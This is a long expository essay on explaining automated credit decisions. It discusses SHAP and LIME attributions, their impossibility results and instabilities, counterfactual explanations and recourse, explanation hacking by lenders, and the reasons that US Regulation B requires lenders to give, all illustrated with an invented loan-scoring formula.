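Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, distinguish two ways of filling in the values of removed features when the baseline is a group. The interventional method draws these values from the whole group, while the conditional method draws them only from people who match the applicant on the remaining features. The two methods give the same results if the features are independent, but features in a credit file seldom are.

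The interventional method runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

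Conditional SHAP avoids impossible people but can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the file also records the age of the applicant's oldest account, which always equals the years of credit history and which the formula doesn't use. Conditional SHAP treats the two features as interchangeable and gives each −9, while interventional SHAP gives −18 to the history and 0 to the copy. Kumar and colleagues show that in models where features interact, adding such a copy also changes the scores of other features. An auditor who suspects that a harmless-looking feature stands in for a protected one may prefer the conditional version because it can give a score to a feature the model doesn't use directly, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the formula did. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional way, but KernelSHAP, their general-purpose version,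 estimates the scores as if the features were independent, so in practice it is interventional.

Defenders of SHAP point out that its division of the score isn't arbitrary. Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley values meet three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, together with the starting point, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
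- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number doesn't fall.

LIME with its usual settings breaks the first condition, the third or both. This gives SHAP an advantage, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise presents SHAP as the unique solution. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate exact SHAP values well above LIME for faithfulness. Once a lender has settled on a baseline and a way of filling gaps, it can't choose whichever division of the score among features suits it. But the theorem doesn't determine those two choices, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind depends on some such assumptions, which users should report.

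The conditions don't guarantee a helpful answer either. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are all 0. If a person's three values are 2, 3 and 10, the output is 60. A missing feature is replaced by its average of 0, which makes the product 0, so the last feature to be switched to its actual value gets credit for the entire 60. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 20. These scores meet all three conditions, but they would be the same for any three values that multiply to 60.

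### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from a feature's relevance score how the model's output would change if that feature changed a little. Its main theorem covers every method, including SHAP, whose scores have two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get on its own. A user might want to know, for example, whether more income would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on income's relevance score does better than a coin toss in the worst case.

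The proof shows that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant, because the score also depends on how the model treats people far away and can be set to any value by changing that treatment alone. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. The output is at its peak there, so any change in x would lower it, even though the positive value could be read as a reason to raise x further.

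Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one very simple family of models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the model's response with the one the explanation implied. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably. These experiments are good evidence about small neural networks, but they don't show how often SHAP would mislead people about a lender's actual model.

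The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour SHAP recovers exactly. For other models, anyone who can run the model can easily try the change and see how the output responds.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider every model that fits what the recipient already knows about the actual model and gives the applicant the same result. They then discard the models that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are more limited than the full set was in how they can treat other, randomly drawn people.

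For the loan formula, SHAP passes this test easily. Suppose the applicant knows the model is linear and knows the averages. The applicant's figures differ from the averages by −4, −4 and −6. Dividing the SHAP scores of −4, +8 and −18 by these differences gives weights of 1, −2 and 3, so the applicant has recovered the lender's formula.

If the applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, the SHAP values reveal nothing about how it treats any finite sample of other people. They depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for imaginary people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. When features are continuous, randomly drawn people share no exact value with the applicant, and a deep enough tree can treat them in any way without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Collecting any number of explanations for other people doesn't help.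 The values become informative once the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth.

This result concerns what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Real credit files contain round figures that many people share, and a recipient may reasonably doubt that a lender would use such an erratic tree. But most applicants know neither the type of model nor its depth, so they have little basis for that doubt. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), several of them propose sending information about stability along with the explanation.

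*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit on ranking correlated features. When several models fit the data equally well but rank such features in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be both faithful to the model in use and stable from one model to the next. A lender that retrains its model every year might therefore tell identical applicants in different years that different features mattered most, even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

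### Disagreement, instability and manipulation

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

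Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. In an online study, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

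More recent comparisons of SHAP and LIME find the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten features but put them in different orders. Home ownership ranked first for LIME but eleventh for SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026), which also uses German credit data, reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differ even on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

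Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because the methods compute different things. The loan formula supports their view. LIME's slopes are 1, −2 and 3, while SHAP's values are −4, +8 and −18, so the signs differ for every feature, yet both lists are exactly right. LIME shows how another thousand euros or another year would change the score, and SHAP shows how the applicant's figures compare with the average. The disagreement is harmless to someone who knows what each list means, but an applicant who receives only one list, labelled "importance", can't tell which of the two meanings applies.

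The same method can also give different results for the same person. LIME draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned about the resulting uncertainty. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared this uncertainty with the effect of how engineers record a feature. Patel trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then, without retraining it, replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Across the bandings, the prediction changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested, but SHAP's number for age changed a great deal for 45% to 94% of them while the prediction stayed the same. The change in LIME's number was usually no bigger than the difference between two of its own runs, because those runs were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's.

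Patel also found that banding hardly changed the ranking of features, so an explanation that gave only the order would have stayed almost the same. Some change in the scores was to be expected, because banding changed the data the model received. More worryingly, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine choices about how to record age or race can change how important these features appear, and that an organisation could deliberately use this to hide discrimination.

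Auditors and engineers can make better use of the scores than applicants can, because they can check them against the model, while applicants usually get only the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic, a flaw the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Shapley values to audit models for unequal treatment and finds them more stable than LIME in a test on synthetic data. For the invented lender, an auditor could compare SHAP values by age group and see that having one year of history changes an applicant's score by 3 × (1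 − 8) = −21 points relative to the average.

### Contrast, difference-makers and selection

SHAP's output is contrastive in form. Kumar and colleagues read it as answering why the model gave this output rather than the average output. But few applicants ask this, and perhaps no real person has the average score. The baseline serves as the foil and can be changed, which can put a different feature first. With the approved neighbour as the baseline (income 36, debts of 10, history of 8 years), income gets 0, debt +8 and history −18. Lipton's account gives the same answer, that history is the only feature that counted against the applicant.

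Whether SHAP identifies the features that made a difference to a decision depends on whether it is applied to the score or to the decision itself. With an average income, the applicant would have scored 34 points and still been refused, so the −4 for income made no difference to the refusal. With an average credit history, the applicant would have scored 48 points and received the loan. SHAP values for the score don't show this difference between income and credit history, but SHAP values for the decision do, because they are −1 for credit history and 0 for the other features. In more complicated models, even the values for the decision may not identify the features that made a difference. Woodward's account requires the effects of particular changes, whereas a Shapley value averages the effects of switching a feature from many starting points. As Kumar and colleagues point out, only one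 of those switches is the one the applicant cares about.

SHAP gives a number to every feature that contributed anything. A lender with fifty features can keep only the largest few. However, a number's size is a poor guide to what belongs in the explanation. In the loan case, history and debt have the two largest numbers, but the applicant's debts are below average. LIME limits the number of features, but it keeps the ones that best reproduce the model's outputs, regardless of what the applicant wanted to know.

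Kumar and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an example from Miller. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. To explain why one beetle grew long wings and another didn't, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline that has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, the Shapley formula gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. The temperature gets the highest score, as it should, but the formula also gives credit to two mutations that most people would leave out of the explanation.

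## Counterfactual explanations and the choice of the nearest alternative

A counterfactual explanation, unlike a feature-relevance score, describes a single change that would have produced a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give such explanations to anyone who asks, regardless of whether the decision was favourable or a human took part in it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant's income had been £45,000.

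The proposal aims to help people understand why they got the decision they did, contest it if they have grounds, and see what they could change to get a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of this requires looking inside the model, which makes the proposal attractive to companies that want to keep their models secret or can't explain them. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned this kind of information with approval.

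The proposal borrows from the theory of knowledge. A fact explains someone's belief if they would stop holding that belief were the fact different, even if the belief is silly. If somebody trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, although it doesn't make the colleague trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual can show that the lender's result depended on the applicant's debts, whether or not debts have anything to do with repayment.

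### Searching for the nearest change

To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the model as it is and looks for a set of figures that makes the following total as small as possible:

λ × (model's output for the new figures − target output)² + distance between the new figures and the actual ones

The first part penalises figures that miss the target, a score of 40 for the invented lender. The second part penalises figures that are far from the applicant's own. The number λ sets how much a miss matters, and the program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

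The distance is the important choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ in it. To compute it, one takes the middle value of the feature in a group of people, works out how far each person is from that value, and takes the middle of those distances. For the loan,

distance = |change in income| / MAD of income + |change in debt| / MAD of debt + |change in history| / MAD of history

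Suppose the deviations among the lender's applicants are 10 for income, 8 for debt and 4 for credit history. The applicant has 30 points and needs 10 more.

| Change that brings the score to 40 | Unscaled size | Deviation | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 thousand | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Debt down by 5 thousand | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| History longer by 3.33 years | 3.33 | 4 | 0.83 |

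Debt has the smallest scaled distance, so the explanation is "With debts of 1,000 euros instead of 6,000, you would have got the loan." With λ at 0.01, the program would stop at a repayment of about 3,400 euros and a score of 36.9, because the penalty for missing the target is so small. With λ at 1, it reaches a score of 39.97, which is still too low for the loan, so the lender has to round up.

Without the scaling, credit history would be nearest, since 3.33 is less than 5 or 10, but that comparison means very little because it compares years with thousands of euros. Even with the scaling, small details of the file can matter. If the file records only whole years, the applicant needs four more years of credit history, and the scaled distance for history rises from 0.83 to 1.0, the same as for income.

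Debt counted in the applicant's favour under SHAP, which compares the applicant with the average, but in the counterfactual explanation debt is the thing to change. An applicant who received both explanations in one letter might well think the lender had made a mistake if the letter didn't mention that they use different comparisons.

Adding up the scaled changes, rather than their squares, also tends to keep the explanation short. If the program minimised the sum of the squared, unscaled changes, its explanation would have the applicant earn 714 euros more, owe 1,429 euros less and wait a little over two years. Those changes would also bring the score to 40, but few people would find the explanation helpful.

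Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score in the entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, and race limited to the two values in the data, the program produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. With the MAD distance, it changed the exam score but not the grades. It also changed the race of the two black students to white, but didn't change the race of the three white students. This would give an auditor very clear evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

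### Possible worlds and rows in a table

Wachter and colleagues describe the nearest counterfactual as a "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. On David Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, if C happens in the possible worlds most like ours apart from A. Lewis's theory is about the outcome of a given change, whereas the search for a counterfactual explanation starts with the outcome, an approval, and looks for the smallest change that leads to it.

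Lewis's worlds are also complete, so in a world where the applicant owes only 1,000 euros, something explains why. Perhaps the applicant sold the car or never bought it, and either would have had other consequences. The program only compares rows of three numbers, and the row it returns differs from the applicant's in one number. Wachter and colleagues say their method is more like the "mini-surgeries" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which set one variable by hand. But Pearl lets the new value affect other variables, while their definition holds all the others constant.

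Treating the features as independent makes good sense when the aim is to check the file for errors. If a clerk typed 6 instead of 1, correcting the entry changes no others, and Wachter and colleagues give the search for wrong entries as one reason for the assumption. It is a much worse assumption about what happens when people change their lives.

The distances in the table also depend on the lender's other applicants, because the deviations are calculated from their data. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula, but its applicants vary more in credit history, with a deviation of 8, and less in debt, with a deviation of 4. The scaled distances are then 0.42 for history and 1.25 for debt, so the same applicant is told that the problem was a short credit history. Wachter and colleagues point out that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the similarity of possible worlds, but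 on Lewis's theory the nearest world would not depend on who else had applied for a loan.

The search itself raises a more basic doubt. In image recognition, the same calculation produces adversarial examples, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mistake one thing for another. Nobody regards these as explanations. Wachter and colleagues reply that adversarial examples come from unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over the entire picture, and that the altered pictures aren't possible worlds because they fall outside the range of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both replies. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, so the changes needn't be spread out, and altered pictures still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so it's hard to call them impossible.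 Browne and Swift conclude that a counterfactual explains something only if its features mean something to the person who receives it, as income and debt do but a pixel doesn't. This seems right, and it applies to credit too. A lender whose model worked directly on millions of card payments could compute the nearest change just as easily, but the applicant might learn only that one payment should have been 40 cents smaller.

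### Who chooses among the true counterfactuals

Any combination of changes that adds ten points to the applicant's score gives a true counterfactual, so there are infinitely many. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what a lender assumes when it picks one. The lender assumes that each change in a feature corresponds to something the applicant can do, and that the spread of the data shows how features compare. It ignores the rest of the applicant's life, and assumes that the model stays the same, that more of a favorable feature is always better, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

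The last of these is often false. A lender usually also sets an interest rate, and an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a cheaper one was possible. The lender decides which rate the explanation tells the applicant how to get, and Barocas and colleagues observe that it could choose the most profitable one.

They would rather measure distance by how much money, time or effort a change requires of the person. Building a longer credit history takes only time, which suits an applicant who wants to renovate a kitchen in four years but is useless to one whose boiler has just broken. The lender doesn't know which of these people is asking. It could find out by collecting information about the applicant's health, family and plans, but the applicant would then give up a lot of privacy for advice that was supposed to increase their independence. Barocas and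 colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They admit that people give lawyers private information without feeling any less free, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest.

A lender can exploit this choice for its own benefit. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes explanation hacking as picking the true counterfactuals that serve the decision-maker. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the fashion for feasible, actionable explanations makes this easier. The invented lender, for example, might worry about complaints that awarding three points for each year of credit history is unfair to the young. Whenever a change in debt alone would have reversed the decision, its letter could cite debt and leave out credit history. Each letter would be accurate, so an outsider who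 checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Counterfactuals can hide the use of race in the same way. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that changes only some other feature is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depended on. Searching for the easiest change makes the problem worse, since nobody can change their race and the search will pass over it. Barocas and colleagues worry that people will conclude that the decision depended on things they could control.

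Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding rather than feasible advice. The applicant would then probably hear about the credit history as well as the debts. Huang and Grote think this isn't enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. They argue convincingly that Kenji should be able to use the second counterfactual to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even though the extra year is the smaller change and its absence may be the main reason for the rejection.

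Another remedy is to give people more counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that a varied set will often be more useful than the single nearest one, and other researchers have built tools that let people try out changes for themselves. Barocas and colleagues warn that with enough answers, people could reconstruct the model. A simple formula takes very few. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up points can work out the ratio of the weights from the three single changes that would each have been just enough for the applicant. A lender that wants to keep its model secret will therefore want to limit the number of counterfactuals it gives, and it will again have to choose which ones to disclose.

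### Changes with side effects

Acting on a counterfactual can also change other features the model uses. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who needs a higher income and finds a better-paid job. The new job resets the length of employment, which the model also considers, so the borrower may still not qualify. A borrower who waits for a raise in the old job is better off, because the length of employment grows in the meantime and a smaller raise is enough. A borrower who is told only about income would not know this.

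Something similar could easily happen with the invented loan. Suppose the applicant's only debt is a two-year-old loan, and their only other account is a year-old credit card with no balance. The lender measures credit history from the oldest open account. If the applicant repays 5,000 euros, the score is 40 and the lender approves the new loan. But if the applicant repays the old loan in full, that account closes and the credit history falls to one year. The score is then 36 − 0 + 3 = 39, so the lender refuses again, and the applicant has no debt left to repay.

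Side effects can also make things easier than the explanation suggests. An applicant who can repay 1,000 euros a year gains two points each year for the repayment and three for the longer history. They would reach 36 − 8 + 12 = 40 after two years, although the letter might lead them to expect a wait of five.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that advice based on the nearest counterfactual can recommend more change than necessary, or a change that doesn't help. In one example, a bank adds a customer's salary to five times their bank balance and lends if the total reaches $225,000. A customer with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The usual method would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the customer saves 30% of any salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.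 In another example, a farming team moves its rice field uphill, based on a counterfactual with a higher altitude. The air there is colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual will generally produce the figures it describes only if the features that the person changes have no effect on other features. Their alternative is to search among actions instead of figures:

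minimise the cost of the action, provided that the model approves the figures that result from the action and all its effects

The program needs the equations of a structural causal model to work out the effects of a person's actions. A feature that the person acts on directly takes its new value. Every other feature keeps its present value, plus any change that the equations imply from changes in its causes. The program can then distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from those that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and those they can change directly, such as a bank balance.

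The researchers tried this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a bad risk, the usual method recommended being six years older. The causal method recommended coming back in a year and asking for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 such people, the usual advice required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These differences depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the data, and on a measure of effort that only compares each change with the feature's range. They show what a lender could achieve if it knew how its applicants' circumstances affect one another, but lenders mostly don't know this.

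Wachter and colleagues defended their simpler method on the ground that accurate causal models are difficult to build and would be very hard for companies to explain to ordinary people. They also accepted that a change of career, for example, could invalidate advice about income. A reasonable compromise would be for lenders to test the few things that people commonly do, such as closing an account or changing jobs, and to mention any that would undo the benefit of following the advice. Lenders would have to think about which changes to test, but they wouldn't need a complete causal model.

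### What recipients assume, and explanation cards

Even where one feature doesn't affect another, people read more into a counterfactual than it contains. To address this, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which add information about stability to an explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, and suggests a balance of $14,000. The applicant plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

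This plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that if $14,000 is enough, a higher income is enough too. It also assumes that the counterfactual is stable and will still hold when she has the money, by which time she will be two years older. Günther and colleagues think that she may also assume stability around the input, meaning that the bank would give much the same advice to people much like her. A complicated model can violate all three assumptions even when the counterfactual is correct.

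The invented formula is monotonic, but its nearest counterfactual still isn't stable. The smallest change needed for approval brings the score to exactly 40, so if the applicant's income falls by one euro while they are repaying the debt, the lender will refuse again. Reducing the debts to 500 euros would leave one point to spare, which covers a fall in income of up to 1,000 euros. A lender that wants its advice to remain valid must therefore recommend somewhat more than the smallest change.

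Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual that is stable in neither sense gives no information about how the model treats people in general, unless the recipient knows something else about the model. Stability in either sense is enough to make the counterfactual informative, but monotonicity alone isn't. A card therefore shows how far the stability extends. If the stability holds only for tiny changes, the recipient can see that the advice is nearly worthless.

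The sample card uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a collection of old loan records with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The system turns down an applicant who has no savings and suggests opening a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, this advice also holds for larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. The card also shows that similar applicants younger than 26.5 years, with no checking account and savings under 100 DM, get the same refusal and the same advice.

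Applicants need the warning about the checking account. Someone who goes to a bank to open one account may well open the other on the same visit, and would not guess that doing so could lose them the loan. Such a card is fairly easy to write for a decision tree, which divides people into groups at fixed values. But for a neural network with hundreds of features, the lender would have to search for the limits of its own advice, and the card might become too long to read. The advantage of cards is that the lender has to deal with these difficulties instead of the applicant.

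A counterfactual explanation describes the model as it is now, but lenders retrain their models regularly. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of the explanation within a certain time. The lender would then bear the risk of changes to the model, which seems fair, since only the lender decides when to make them.

### Two grounds, each sufficient for refusal

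Sometimes no single change would help. Suppose another lender, instead of computing a score, refuses everyone who has an income under 40 thousand or a credit history under three years. The applicant has an income of 36 thousand and a history of two years, and so fails both tests. If only one of these were raised above its threshold, the lender would still refuse because of the other. A lender that looks only for single changes will find none that reverses the refusal, and it might conclude that neither feature made any difference.

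The search that Wachter and colleagues describe does better because it can change several features at once. It would find that an income of 40 and a history of three years are together enough for approval. The applicant could act on this, but would not learn that either shortcoming alone was enough for a refusal, or that no income, however high, could have made up for the missing year.

SHAP values for the decision don't settle the matter either. With the average applicant as the baseline (income 40, history eight years), the first feature switched to the applicant's value turns the approval into a refusal, and switching the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −1/2. If a more generous lender refuses only people who fail both tests, the first switch changes nothing and the second causes the refusal, so each feature again gets −1/2. The two explanations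 are identical, even though the applicant has to fix both problems at the strict lender and only one of them at the generous lender.

Lawyers have long known of the same difficulty with the but-for test, which treats something as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the standard example, two fires start separately, merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Since the house would still have burned down if either fire had been absent, neither counts as a cause under this test. Courts have made exceptions for such cases because the result is absurd. Some legal theorists prefer to ask whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, as each fire was.

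An income of 36 thousand is enough on its own for the strict lender to refuse the applicant, and so is a history of two years. Minimal sufficient sets were of little use for the invented formula, but here they give the applicant the right information by listing these as two separate reasons for the refusal.

The difficulty is more serious when the grounds are illegal. Huang and Grote describe a model for which "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" and "If you were a man, you would have been offered an interview" are both false, but "If you were a white man, you would have been offered an interview" is true. A black woman who tested one change at a time would find no sign of discrimination, although the model discriminates on both grounds. To be certain of detecting it, she would have to test every combination of changes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially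 with the number of suspect features. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, three features have seven combinations and ten have 1,023.

### The ethics of recourse

Much of the interest in counterfactuals comes from the hope that they will give people recourse. Huang and Grote describe two accounts of why recourse matters morally. In one, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them are regular enough to understand and bad outcomes can be corrected. People usually want a loan for something else, such as a home or a business, so an applicant who has no idea how to get the loan can't plan for those things either. On this view, recourse is a basic good for anyone who has to make plans over time.

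Sullivan and Verreault-Julien start instead from the capability approach, which measures how well off people are by the real options they have. Telling someone to repay 5,000 euros gives them a real option only if they can find the money. On this account, lenders should therefore go beyond a single nearest counterfactual and offer several different suggestions that the person could actually carry out, at costs and over periods that suit different lives.

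Both accounts explain well why an applicant would want advice, but they are less convincing as accounts of everything a lender owes. Advice about how to meet the lender's conditions treats those conditions as acceptable and leaves all the work to the applicant. Huang and Grote note that such advice is misleading when the decision itself was wrong. They also point out that organisations can use recourse to steer people's behaviour, such as their choice of education, and that some people find this paternalistic even when the advice is good.

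Recourse and contestability also call for different counterfactuals. People can act only on features they can change, but they mostly can't change the features that most clearly make a decision unlawful, such as race, sex or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes, so two of the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for their proposal conflict. Suppose the lender's formula gave extra points for age. "Had you been 45, you would have got the loan" would be strong support for a complaint, though the applicant couldn't act on it. A lender that followed the usual recommendation to leave out features the applicant can't change would not give this explanation.

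## The specific reasons that US credit law requires

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. The Senate committee behind the change expected that lenders who had to state their reasons would find it harder to discriminate. It also hoped that applicants would learn where their credit fell short, so they could do better next time, and that some would notice mistakes they could ask the lender to correct.

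The Act leaves the details to Regulation B, a set of rules that the Federal Reserve originally wrote. Congress transferred the job in July 2011 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the rules that December as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

### What a lender must say, and what it can leave out

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal ones, the few that mattered most. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your score was too low" fits everyone the lender refuses on score and gives none of them anything to check or change, though Lewis would find some value even in that.

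The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives further details. Lenders take it seriously because the Act protects them from liability if they follow it in good faith. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. The invented lender therefore could not lawfully give an insecure job as a reason, however sensible it sounds, because the formula takes no account of jobs.

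The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB gives the example that a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the refusal, the lender has to name it, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. The applicant with 30 points might therefore receive a letter that gives only "income" as the reason. The lender doesn't have to mention the weights, the threshold of 40 or the fact that an income of 46 would have been enough. The law thus requires neither a counterfactual nor a justification.

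Other comments cover decisions that involve more than a score. A lender that automatically refuses applicants because of one factor, such as a past bankruptcy, must name that factor. The strict lender with separate minimums for income and credit history would presumably have to name both to an applicant who falls short on both, even though raising only one of them would not reverse the refusal.

Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgment. The reasons must then come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both parts, and there should preferably be no more than four in total.

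A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in refusing credit and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Lenders can't give this list as their reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because that Act requires reasons for the whole decision, which may have depended on more than the score.

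### Two lawful methods, two different reasons

The invented lender has only three features, so it could name all of them. A lender with fifty has to select, and the official interpretation describes two ways of doing so. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a comparison group, then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The comparison group is either the applicants who only just passed or everyone who applied.

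The applicant's income of 36 is worth 36 points, debts of 6 are worth −12, and two years of history are worth 6.

| | Applicant's points | Average, just approved | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 50 | −14 | 40 | −4 |
| Debt | −12 | −16 | +4 | −20 | +8 |
| History | 6 | 6 | 0 | 24 | −18 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | −10 | 44 | −14 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, the applicant falls short on income alone, so the lender lists "income" on the notice. If the lender uses all applicants as the baseline, the applicant falls furthest behind on credit history, so the lender lists "length of credit history" and might add income as a second reason. The CFPB accepts either method, so the lender can lawfully choose a baseline that changes the stated reason, even though the formula, the file and the decision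 stay the same.

This makes it difficult to say what "principal" means. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, yet credit history is the main reason under one approved method and not a reason at all under the other. The word seems to have no meaning here until somebody chooses a comparison group, and the law lets the lender choose it. The comment doesn't require a lender to use the same method for every applicant, which makes explanation hacking possible.

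The first method does have the advantage of always producing at least one reason in a points system like this one. A refused applicant's total is always below the average total of the people who passed, so the differences add up to a negative number, and at least one factor must count as a reason. The second method doesn't guarantee this. If the lender's average applicant had an income of 30, debts of 10 and one year of history, the refused applicant would be better than average on all three, and the method would produce no reasons.

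The first method also comes closer to explaining what most applicants want to know, which is why they didn't get a loan when others did. But an average can hide the different ways people pass. The neighbour from the earlier example, who scored exactly 40, belongs to the group that just passed, yet comparing the applicant with the neighbour alone would give credit history as the reason.

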